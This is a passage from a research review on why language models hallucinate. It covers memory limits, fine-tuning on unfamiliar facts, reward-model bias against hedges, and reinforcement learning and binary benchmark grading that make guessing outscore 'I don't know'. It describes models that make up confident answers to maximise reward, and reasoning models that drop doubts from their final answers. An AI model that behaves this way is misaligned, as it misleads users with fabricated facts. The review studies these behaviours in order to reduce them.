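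Limited memory is the most plausible explanation. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model that was trained on every fact, without errors, and may reject anything else. Its only limitation is memory. If true statements are rare among plausible ones, a model that recognizes every fact but wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the falsehoods needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, so halving ε takes one more bit per fact. A false acceptance rate of 1% requires 6.6 bits per fact, and a rate of 0.01% requires 13.3.

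Guo and Li prove that when a model's memory is limited, it does better under the usual training loss by staying confident about every fact and giving some falsehoods the same confidence than by forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of all of them. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books. This makes abstention harder, because a model can't use its confidence to filter out a falsehood that it rates as highly as a fact.

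*The Cost of Compression* (2026) draws the same distinction between facts a model has never seen and facts it has seen but can't recall. In its experiments, packing more unrelated facts into a fixed amount of added capacity raised the error rate on facts the model had seen. Letting a model look things up helps with such errors because it no longer has to store the facts itself.

### Tests on small models

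Researchers can't easily check the singleton bound on a commercial model because its training data is usually secret. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained small models on data they generated. They first trained very simple models, which generate each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They set the singleton rate by changing how unevenly the facts repeated. As this rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate (here, the share of generated statements that were false) rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

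The rise was less steep than the theorem alone might suggest, but miscalibration also grew with the singleton rate, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to which quantities should rise and fall together rather than strictly checking it, because the exact proportions varied a lot between models and datasets.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when the data contained fewer singletons. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some of the training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. This fits the theory, in which a larger δ allows a lower error rate. With the repetition, however, the model's recall of facts stopped improving, whereas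 it kept improving under normal training.

The 40% figure deserves less weight than it has received. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition made hallucinations more frequent, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might start inserting the repeated facts everywhere. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Kalai's and Vempala's initials and employers, so this was hardly an independent test of their theory. The link between singletons and errors looks well supported in these small models, but how closely it holds in a model trained on trillions of tokens is still unknown.

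### Are hallucinations inevitable?

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies to base models that stay calibrated, a narrower claim than the title suggests. A finished chatbot has been through post-training, which often disturbs calibration, and it may also search the web. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say the same of the later work, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. As a simple proof, they describe a program that answers from a database and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates.

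Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. Their main argument uses diagonalization, a method from Georg Cantor's work on infinity. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. They add that no program can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, so any model that always answers such questions yes or no will get infinitely many wrong.

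These proofs address whether a model can answer every question correctly, not whether it can avoid stating falsehoods. In the halting argument, the model can only answer yes or no, and in the diagonal argument, "I don't know" counts as wrong whenever the constructed truth is something else. If abstentions don't count as hallucinations, neither argument shows that the database program must hallucinate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) further objects that even if a model must fail on infinitely many inputs, good enough data and algorithms can make the probability of encountering one arbitrarily small.

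Das and Srivastava (2026) raise a more relevant challenge in *Innovation* by asking whether a model could avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They prove that this isn't enough in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, where any model that produces statements absent from its training data will almost certainly produce false ones. This is because if at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, and nothing in the data favours one over another, each has at most a 0.1% chance of being true.

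The assumption that nothing favours one unseen statement over another is reasonable for birthdays, but it fails for arithmetic because a model that has learned the rules can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. Das and Srivastava also note that hallucinations could be reduced by feedback on whether outputs are true, which the setting leaves out. If the training text contains "I don't know", that answer isn't a new statement, so a model can still avoid errors by abstaining.

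Kalai and colleagues are therefore right that this mathematics doesn't force a finished product to hallucinate. But their database program avoids errors by declining to answer almost everything people ask chatbots. A model that answers far more questions has to distinguish the facts it has stored from plausible falsehoods. According to Guo and Li, a model with limited memory can't reject all of those falsehoods without also rejecting some of the facts it has learned.

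## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reduce abstention

A base model abstains about as often as the text it learned from, and not especially on questions it can't answer. Post-training could change that, since developers choose the examples and rewards, but common methods have often pushed models further towards answering. The evidence is strongest for instruction tuning on facts the model doesn't know and for reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. It is weaker for preference training, because some models abstained more afterwards.

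### Instruction tuning on unfamiliar facts

The people and models that write instruction-tuning examples can include facts that the base model lacks. Suppose an example asks when a minor painter was born and gives the right date, but the base model never learned that date. The main thing it can learn from the example is to answer such questions with a date, so the example trains it to guess even though the answer is accurate.

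In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from memory and varied the proportion of examples that contained facts new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than facts that matched its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. The increase therefore seems to come from learning the new facts, so stopping training early should limit it.

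The same year, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a fine-tuned model met an unfamiliar question, its answer tended to resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its training data. The model would produce a confident date if those responses contained confident dates, but it could learn to produce "I don't know" if they contained that instead.

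In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary chatbot training data rather than short quiz answers. They split each training response into single claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, already knew them. For each claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and at most two drew a contradicting one. By this test, the base model knew 79% of the claims that required knowledge, leaving about a fifth that it did not know.

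They then built three training sets with the same prompts. Each contained 1,777 answers and 302 responses that declined to answer, and only the share of known claims in the answers differed on purpose. Afterwards, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages:

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Supported share of the claims made | Supported claims in total |
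|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models had seen equally many examples of declining, about one in seven, but only the first learned much from them. This is probably because the answers in its training set matched what the model knew, so it could learn to answer when it knew the facts and decline when it didn't. In the other two sets, many answers went beyond what the model knew, so its own knowledge was no longer a reliable cue. Nearly all the abstentions disappeared when only half the claims were unknown, which suggests that adding some "I don't know" examples to an ordinary dataset may achieve little.

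The experiment covers one small model and one dataset, and the training answers with only unknown claims had somewhat fewer claims than the others. The model that declined most also gave the fewest supported facts. Becker and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with their full method, which rewrites training responses to remove unknown claims. The resulting model declined more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones. On an instruction-following test, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

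Training on more ordinary data didn't make the model abstain more. A model trained on the original volunteer-written responses declined to write four of the 500 biographies, and one trained on the much larger Tülu 3 instruction set declined one.

Other mechanisms may add to the errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Becker and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that attributes errors to forgetting, in which new facts interfere with the model's memory of old ones. These mechanisms could explain why a tuned model makes more mistakes, but not why the number of declined biographies fell from 214 to 13.

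### Preference training and hedged answers

If the reward model used in preference training marks down expressions of doubt, the language model has a reason to drop them.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with a phrase that stressed certainty, and −1.86 to statements with a hedge. Human raters similarly disfavoured hedged responses, but they didn't favour responses that stressed certainty.

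Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one at the top of a leading ranking. They compared plain answers with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should score plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

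Reward models show this bias even though they have some information about which answers are doubtful. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. The corrected models preferred the plain wording on questions where they ranked the right answer first, and the hedged wording on questions where they didn't.

Hedging differs from abstaining, however, because a hedged answer such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's 15 June" still gives the reader a date. These experiments also scored responses that the researchers had written or edited, so they show a pressure on language models but don't measure how much it changes the models' responses.

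### Calibration before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that post-training could damage a model's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it assigns to answers match how often those answers are right. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on the same part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It grouped the probabilities that the model assigned to each question's options A to D by size, and plotted each group against how often the options in it were right. A perfectly calibrated model would follow the diagonal. GPT-4 stayed close to the diagonal after pretraining and moved well away from it after post-training.

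The plots compare the start of post-training with the end, so they can't show which stage caused the change. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) separated the stages in other models and found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration, while training on human preferences did little further damage. But post-training greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

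Some of the lost calibration may also be easy to recover. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that models trained on human preferences looked very miscalibrated, but that a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. Raising the temperature evens out a model's probabilities, so with two options, a setting of 2.5 turns 97% into 80%. If the same correction works for every question, the model must still assign lower probabilities to its doubtful answers than to its safe ones, and is only overconfident in all of them. Those models, at least, would then still have the information needed to abstain.

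### Why rewarding only correct answers removes abstention

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{answer}] = p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{abstain}] = 0$$

A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

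GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model respond to the same question several times, then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. On a hard question, a model abstains five times, guesses wrong 19 times and guesses right once. The average reward is 1/25, or 0.04, so the correct guess is 0.96 above average and every other response is 0.04 below it. These differences add up to 0.96 − 19 × 0.04 = +0.20 for the guesses and −0.20 for the abstentions. The algorithm therefore shifts probability from abstaining to guessing, even though 19 of the 20 guesses were wrong.

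Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a general formula for a choice between two kinds of response. If the model answers with probability *h* and abstains otherwise, and each question gets *n* responses, the expected push towards answering is

$$(n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,(\mu_{\text{answer}} - \mu_{\text{abstain}})$$

where each *μ* is the expected reward for that kind of response. With the usual rule, the last bracket is simply *p*. The push is then positive as long as the model sometimes answers, sometimes abstains and has any chance of being right. It fades only as abstentions disappear from the model's responses. If the model no longer abstains at all during training, the rewards can't bring abstention back, because there is nothing to reinforce.

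The formula also shows that training reduces abstention mostly through questions the model can answer. At the same rate of abstention, a question with a 70% chance of success reduces abstention 14 times as strongly as one with a 5% chance. A question with no possible answer doesn't directly reduce abstention, because *p* is zero. But Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis also covers how an update on one question changes the model's behaviour on others, to the extent that the model handles them similarly. A model that learns never to abstain on solvable problems can therefore stop abstaining on unsolvable ones too.

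Their experiments support the comparison of expected rewards. In one, a small Qwen model did school mathematics, and "I don't know" also earned something. Across this and their other settings, which involved logic puzzles and faulty computer programs, no run that started with a higher expected reward for attempting an answer ended with the model making almost no attempts. (A reward for abstention can tip the balance the other way, and several newer training methods rely on this.)

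### Testing models before and after reinforcement learning

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether abstention actually disappears. They trained four open models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using the usual 1-or-0 reward. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. All the problems were meant to be solvable, so abstaining was never rewarded.

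They tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer. One consists of school-style word problems (UMWP), one of factual questions such as where all aliens live (SelfAware), and one of competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini altered to make them unsolvable (SUM). In one of the original competition problems, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive whole numbers, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. The SUM version no longer says where the run starts. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

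Abstention fell in all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, abstained on 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. None of the models abstained often before training, and training removed most of the abstention there was.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with one change. They replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned the reward of 1. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, first after standard training and then after the changed version:

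| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Both versions used reinforcement learning, so that alone can't explain the low abstention rates. The rates depended on whether training included questions for which abstaining was rewarded. The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but it learned to abstain when 30% were.

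The jump on factual questions is striking because all the training was in mathematics, but it is hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues checked accuracy on answerable questions only in mathematics and related science, so a model that abstains on 99% of unanswerable factual questions may have learned to recognize them or may have started to decline factual questions in general. The altered problems were also imperfect, as two of the researchers reviewed a sample and judged that about 87% of o3-mini's alterations had worked.

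### Reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* found that two reasoning models abstained less often than the ordinary chat models they came from on questions that called for abstention. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B abstained on 46% of these questions, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. On answerable questions, the reasoning models were more accurate than the originals, by three and five percentage points respectively.

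In the benchmark, abstention includes asking for a missing detail or correcting a false assumption, as well as saying "I don't know". For some of the questions, the researchers took ordinary mathematics problems and removed everything before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

Longer reasoning didn't increase abstention. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Its reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that the final answer omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain.

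These falls are weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than they might seem, because R1 Distill and s1.1 learned to reason by imitating other models' worked solutions, not through reinforcement learning of their own. Such imitation is closer to instruction tuning. If those solutions nearly always ended in an answer, the models would have learned to end that way too. OpenAI's o1, which did learn through reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, about the same as ordinary chat models.

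### Following a model through each stage

The cleanest way to compare training stages is to test the same model after each one, which is possible when developers publish the intermediate versions. *AbstentionBench* did this for two sizes of Tülu 3, and Becker and colleagues for the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different measure on the smaller Tülu 3. Across 22,267 factual questions, they counted the wrong answers in which the model gave its own words an average probability of at least 95%.

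| After | Tülu 3 8B: abstention recall | Tülu 3 70B: abstention recall | Olmo 3 7B: biographies declined, of 500 | Tülu 3 8B: confident wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44% | 49% | not tested | 63 |
| Instruction tuning | 43% | 57% | 9 | 258 |
| Preference training | 53% | 67% | 200 | 621 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 51% | 66% | 229 | 852 |

The first three columns show that abstention does not fall at every training stage. Preference training raised it in all three models, even though reward models are biased against hedges. Reinforcement learning lowered it by one or two points in Tülu 3 and raised it in Olmo 3. The drop in Tülu 3 is small given that the benchmark's language-model judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. *KARL* (2026) states the general view that standard reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes abstention less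 likely, but in these models the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the training recipe.

The training data probably explains part of the difference. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used mathematics and precise instruction-following, where an abstention earns no reward. Olmo 3's also included general chat, where the language model that scored the responses could reward a sensible "I don't know". Preference training will also teach a model to admit ignorance if the preferred responses to questions about obscure people do so. Olmo 3 also became more accurate. The share of claims in its biographies that were supported rose from 31% after instruction tuning to 52% at the end of training, and the total number of supported claims rose slightly.

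Tülu 3 8B was also the model in which confident errors rose at every stage, from 63 to 852. It became better at abstaining on questions that call for it, but also more confident in its wrong answers about obscure facts. These results are compatible because many questions in *AbstentionBench* contain a clue that they can't be answered as asked, such as a false premise or a missing number. A question about an obscure person's occupation contains no such clue, so the model has to detect that it lacks the knowledge, and its confidence is the most obvious signal of that.

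Confident right answers also increased, from 6.5% of all questions to 24.6%. But among answers with at least 95% confidence, the share that were wrong rose from about 4% to 13%. A developer who let the model answer only above that threshold would get many more right answers after post-training, but each answer would be less likely to be right.

The exact counts are uncertain because Huang and colleagues report conflicting figures for some models, with tables that differ on whether tuning made Mistral-7B more or less accurate. The direction of the change is more credible because it agrees with the GPT-4 plots and with the unreliable calibration that Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in post-trained models.

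### A default "can't answer" circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answers or declines a question. They studied its features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognizable concepts, and its circuits, which are chains of features that influence one another.

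Anthropic reports that Claude declines to answer by default. When Claude is asked about something it knows, it activates features that suppress this default circuit, according to researchers quoted by VentureBeat. Claude abstains unless it detects that it knows the subject, so it doesn't have to detect its own ignorance.

The researchers tested this by interfering with the circuit. They asked Claude about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, and it declined to answer. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they then artificially added signals of familiarity, and the model began to hallucinate about him. Treating the name as familiar was enough to stop it from abstaining, but it still knew nothing about Batkin, so it could only invent an answer.

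The same thing can happen without interference when a model recognizes a name but doesn't have the fact in question. A researcher's name may appear on hundreds of papers while his birthday appears almost nowhere. The name is familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, so the model makes up a date. This would explain why a model can be wrong about well-known people yet decline to answer about unknown ones. It also suggests that people should be most careful with minor details about famous subjects.

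In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) broke a model's internal activity into simpler parts and found related signals. Some of these parts detect whether the model recognizes a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. The default to decline may be less common. Claude 3.5 Haiku is only one model, and the models that Shi and colleagues trained evidently had no strong default of this kind, since they almost never abstained after standard reinforcement learning.

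### Does the tendency start in pretraining?

*H-Neurons (2025)* identifies a set of neurons whose activity predicts hallucinations in instruction-tuned models. The researchers tested the same neurons in the corresponding base models and concluded that the neurons originated in pretraining. Amplifying these neurons made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow harmful instructions and agree with the user. The researchers interpret this as a general tendency to go along with requests at the expense of accuracy.

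The evidence linking hallucination to specific neurons is still incomplete. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that the original study tested whether its predictions carried over from one dataset to another, but did not directly measure whether different datasets identify the same neurons. Even if the neurons do date from pretraining, they don't necessarily determine whether a finished chatbot abstains. A mechanism that continues text in the expected way is useful to a base model in many contexts, and later training can strengthen or restrain it.

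The controlled experiments are more informative because they hold pretraining fixed. Becker and colleagues produced two models from the same base model, one that declined 214 biographies and one that declined four. Shi and colleagues used a different base model to produce models that abstained on 1% and 81% of unanswerable word problems. Pretraining determines which facts a model lacks and which plausible falsehoods it could give instead. Whether it gives those falsehoods or abstains depends largely on post-training.

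Developers could therefore restore much of the lost abstention with fairly modest changes to their data, but accuracy would fall. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, including 10% unanswerable problems in the data lowered most models' scores on answerable mathematics by a few points, and by as many as ten points on one small set of competition problems. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show this drop but not the increase in abstention.

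## Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best strategy

Developers who rank their models by accuracy have a reason to reject training that gets a model to abstain again, because it lowers accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through post-training because most benchmarks reward guessing. The mathematical part of their argument is short and hard to dispute, but there is much less evidence for their claims about how benchmarks influence developers.

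### Some guess always beats abstaining

Under binary grading, an answer is worth giving if it has any chance of being right. Whatever a model believes, even if it has no idea which answer is right, at least one answer has a higher expected score than abstaining (Observation 1 of the 2025 paper).

Suppose a question has a finite list of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. The grader gives every abstention 0 and every other response either 0 or 1, with at least one response getting 1. The model has all this information but not the answer key, so it assigns a probability to each possible key.

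Each of those keys marks some answer correct, so the model can be certain that a correct answer exists. The probabilities of the individual answers must then add up to at least 1:

$$\sum_{r}\Pr[r \text{ is marked correct}] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{some } r \text{ is marked correct}] \;=\; 1$$

Under binary grading, a correct answer earns one point, while wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, so an answer's expected score is its probability of being correct. If a question has a finite number of possible answers and at least one is correct, these probabilities add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero. At least one answer therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

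Because the probabilities of the *k* possible answers add up to 1, the likeliest has a probability of at least 1/*k*, and guessing it earns at least 1/*k* of a point on average. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would score about 2.7 points on average and give about 997 wrong dates. A model that always abstains makes no errors but scores zero, so an accuracy leaderboard ranks it lower.

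The proof assumes that the answer key lists an answer other than "I don't know." Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, don't meet this condition, such as who probably planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim were both seen running from the explosion. The key lists "I don't know" as correct, so abstaining earns the point and Observation 1 doesn't apply. The observation still applies when an answer exists but the model can't find it, as with an unlisted birthday.

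The proof doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its beliefs, so the result holds for models of any size, with or without a search engine. If a search turns up the birthday, the model can give it. If the search finds nothing, a guess still has a 1 in 365 chance of being marked right, while an abstention earns no credit. Search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounted letters. A larger model will be unsure less often, but guessing is still its best strategy when it is unsure.

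Small models may recognize their limits more easily than larger ones. On OpenAI's page about the paper, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can decline to answer, while a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer correctly. Right-or-wrong grading gives neither model any credit for declining.

### How ten popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

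Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. Two of the leaderboards combine existing tests: the Capabilities board of HELM, a large evaluation project, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models. The other two are for SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

| Benchmark | Task | Marking | Credit for "I don't know" |
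|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
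| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | Multiple choice or match | None |
| IFEval | Precise instructions, such as "no commas" | Check of each instruction | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 real software problems | The fix passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | Real user chats | Language model gives 1 to 10 | Partial |

WildBench is only a partial exception. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. By that wording, "I don't know" would score below a helpful-looking response with made-up facts. This is an inference from the rubric, as Kalai and colleagues didn't measure how WildBench's judges score abstentions.

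Kalai and colleagues report the same result for the same ten benchmarks in their 2026 *Nature* article, but they didn't repeat the survey. The access dates are still from June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. Mohsin and colleagues report binary grading for eight of the ten, but this probably isn't independent confirmation, because they cite papers from 2023, before Humanity's Last Exam existed.

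The survey's ten benchmarks are a small sample. HELM alone contains hundreds of tests, and some of them, including BBQ, accept "I don't know". But developers advertise results on the ten. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published scores on those three and on IFEval and MATH. The survey is good evidence about the scores that got the most attention in mid-2025, but weaker evidence about what developers measure privately.

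### Nearly equal accuracy, very different errors

OpenAI's page shows how much accuracy can hide. It compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the newer model, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini higher, but a penalty of just over 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer would reverse the order.

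The exact figures depend on how the models are run. When Kalai and colleagues reran them for *Nature*, the gap was 4.6 points in accuracy and 56 points in errors.

### How a benchmark changes a model's behaviour

On OpenAI's page, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that most of them encourage guessing. A benchmark score doesn't change a model by itself, but the incentive to guess can affect a model in two ways.

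Right-or-wrong grading affects models more directly through the training reward, since reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually applies the same rule as a mathematics benchmark. In a December 2025 talk on the paper, Vempala said that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Experiments by Shi and colleagues support his description, since abstention fell in all four models they trained this way.

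Right-or-wrong grading also encourages guessing indirectly, because developers compare scores when they make choices such as which model to release. Suppose two candidate models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64%. A developer who sees only the two scores will keep the second model and the settings that produced it. Several rounds of such choices will favour guessing, even though nobody has asked for it.

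Right-or-wrong grading also discourages techniques for reducing hallucination. A method that makes a model abstain when it is unsure usually removes some lucky guesses, so the model's score drops. When Kalai and colleagues tried one such method on four frontier models, both errors and accuracy fell in all four.

This indirect route is plausible, and the report on Olmo 3 shows that at least one developer picks candidate models by their benchmark results. But the SimpleQA comparison fits poorly with the strong version of the claim, because a lower accuracy score on that test didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a more cautious model. GPT-5-thinking-mini came out after o4-mini, even though it scored lower on accuracy and declined to answer half the questions. It may have done better on other benchmarks, or OpenAI may have cared about its error rate.

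### Why one more hallucination test may not help

Kalai and colleagues think that adding a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers won't be enough to stop models from guessing. They compare guessing to another bad habit, starting too many responses with "Certainly". A single test for that word can fix the habit, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score. But a model that abstains gives up the points that lucky guesses would earn on every accuracy test.

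Suppose a developer adds up a model's scores on ten accuracy tests and one hallucination test. If the model stops guessing, and so loses 2 points on each accuracy test and gains 15 on the hallucination test, its total falls by 5. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They also cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted.

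The example works only because it gives every test the same weight. If the developer counted the hallucination test twice, the total would rise by 10. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 commentary on the preprint's abstract and introduction, is similarly sceptical that rescoring old benchmarks would do more than adding new ones, and asks whether the supposed advantage is greater attention or just lower cost. The closest thing to a reply is on OpenAI's page, where Kalai and colleagues say that good hallucination tests already exist but have little effect against hundreds of accuracy tests. This explains why developers might ignore a new test, but it doesn't show that they would have to.

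At least one leading company, Anthropic, now publishes a score that deducts points for errors. The *Nature* article takes its example of a net score from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. The best net score on AA-Omniscience has also risen steeply since late 2025, which shows that the abundance of accuracy tests didn't prevent progress. The rise doesn't show that the benchmark changed models' behaviour, because they also learned more facts over that time.

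### What the argument leaves open

Observation 1 describes a test-taker that tries to maximize its score. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from benchmarks. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk. The *Nature* article later added experiments, but they test the proposed remedy and don't trace where existing models learned to guess.

As *Paper close reading* points out, the general claim that training rewards guessing is close to true by definition. If a hallucination is a guess made under uncertainty, and models still hallucinate after training, then training must have rewarded guessing or at least failed to discourage it enough. This leaves open which part of training is responsible.

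Another question in the commentary is why developers couldn't train a model to guess only on multiple-choice tests. This matters because five of the ten benchmarks are wholly or partly multiple choice. Guessing on a multiple-choice exam harms nobody, and Observation 1 doesn't show that a model that learns to do so will also make up a birthday for a user. Kalai and colleagues do give a reason to expect some of the guessing to carry over to ordinary use. Most benchmark questions don't state how they will be scored, so a model has little information for distinguishing an exam from ordinary use and ends up "always in exam mode".

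Models don't seem to be stuck in that mode, however. The commentary tested newer models on the question about Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 recognized that they didn't know. DeepSeek's current model gave three wrong dates, but said it didn't know when explicitly offered that option. The trials were few and informal, but they suggest that some guessing depends on how a model reads the request, which a small change of wording can alter.

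The same author wondered why leading commercial models hallucinate less even as their benchmark scores rise, since errors shouldn't fall this way if developers pursued only accuracy. One answer is that models now know more and so guess less often. Another is that developers also work on hallucination directly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature* that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Their argument is therefore better read as a claim that accuracy tests slow progress than as a prediction that nothing will improve while those tests dominate.

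### Other reasons for models to guess

Pretraining already gives models the habit of guessing, which persists unless post-training removes it. Kalai and colleagues accept that pretraining causes the habit and point to benchmarks to explain why post-training hasn't removed it.

Human raters and automated judges also push models toward guessing. Mohsin and colleagues argue that reward models inherit human raters' preference for confident, fluent answers. A judge that can't check a fact may also give full marks to a convincing falsehood. Observation 1 still holds, because it concerns the chance of being marked right, but a penalty for errors would no longer reliably discourage guessing. For example, if a guess has a 10% chance of being right and a wrong answer loses one point, the expected score with a perfect judge is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so abstaining is better. If the judge accepts half of all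 wrong answers, the guess passes 55% of the time and its expected score is 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.1.

In theory, hallucination can persist even without benchmarks and even if the reward favours truth. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses a model that learns from an imperfect reward model and wrongly treats fluency as its target. If the reward model approves true responses more often than false ones, a learner that understood the reward correctly would become truthful. The mistaken learner can settle on either truth or hallucination, depending on its starting point and on chance in the training data.

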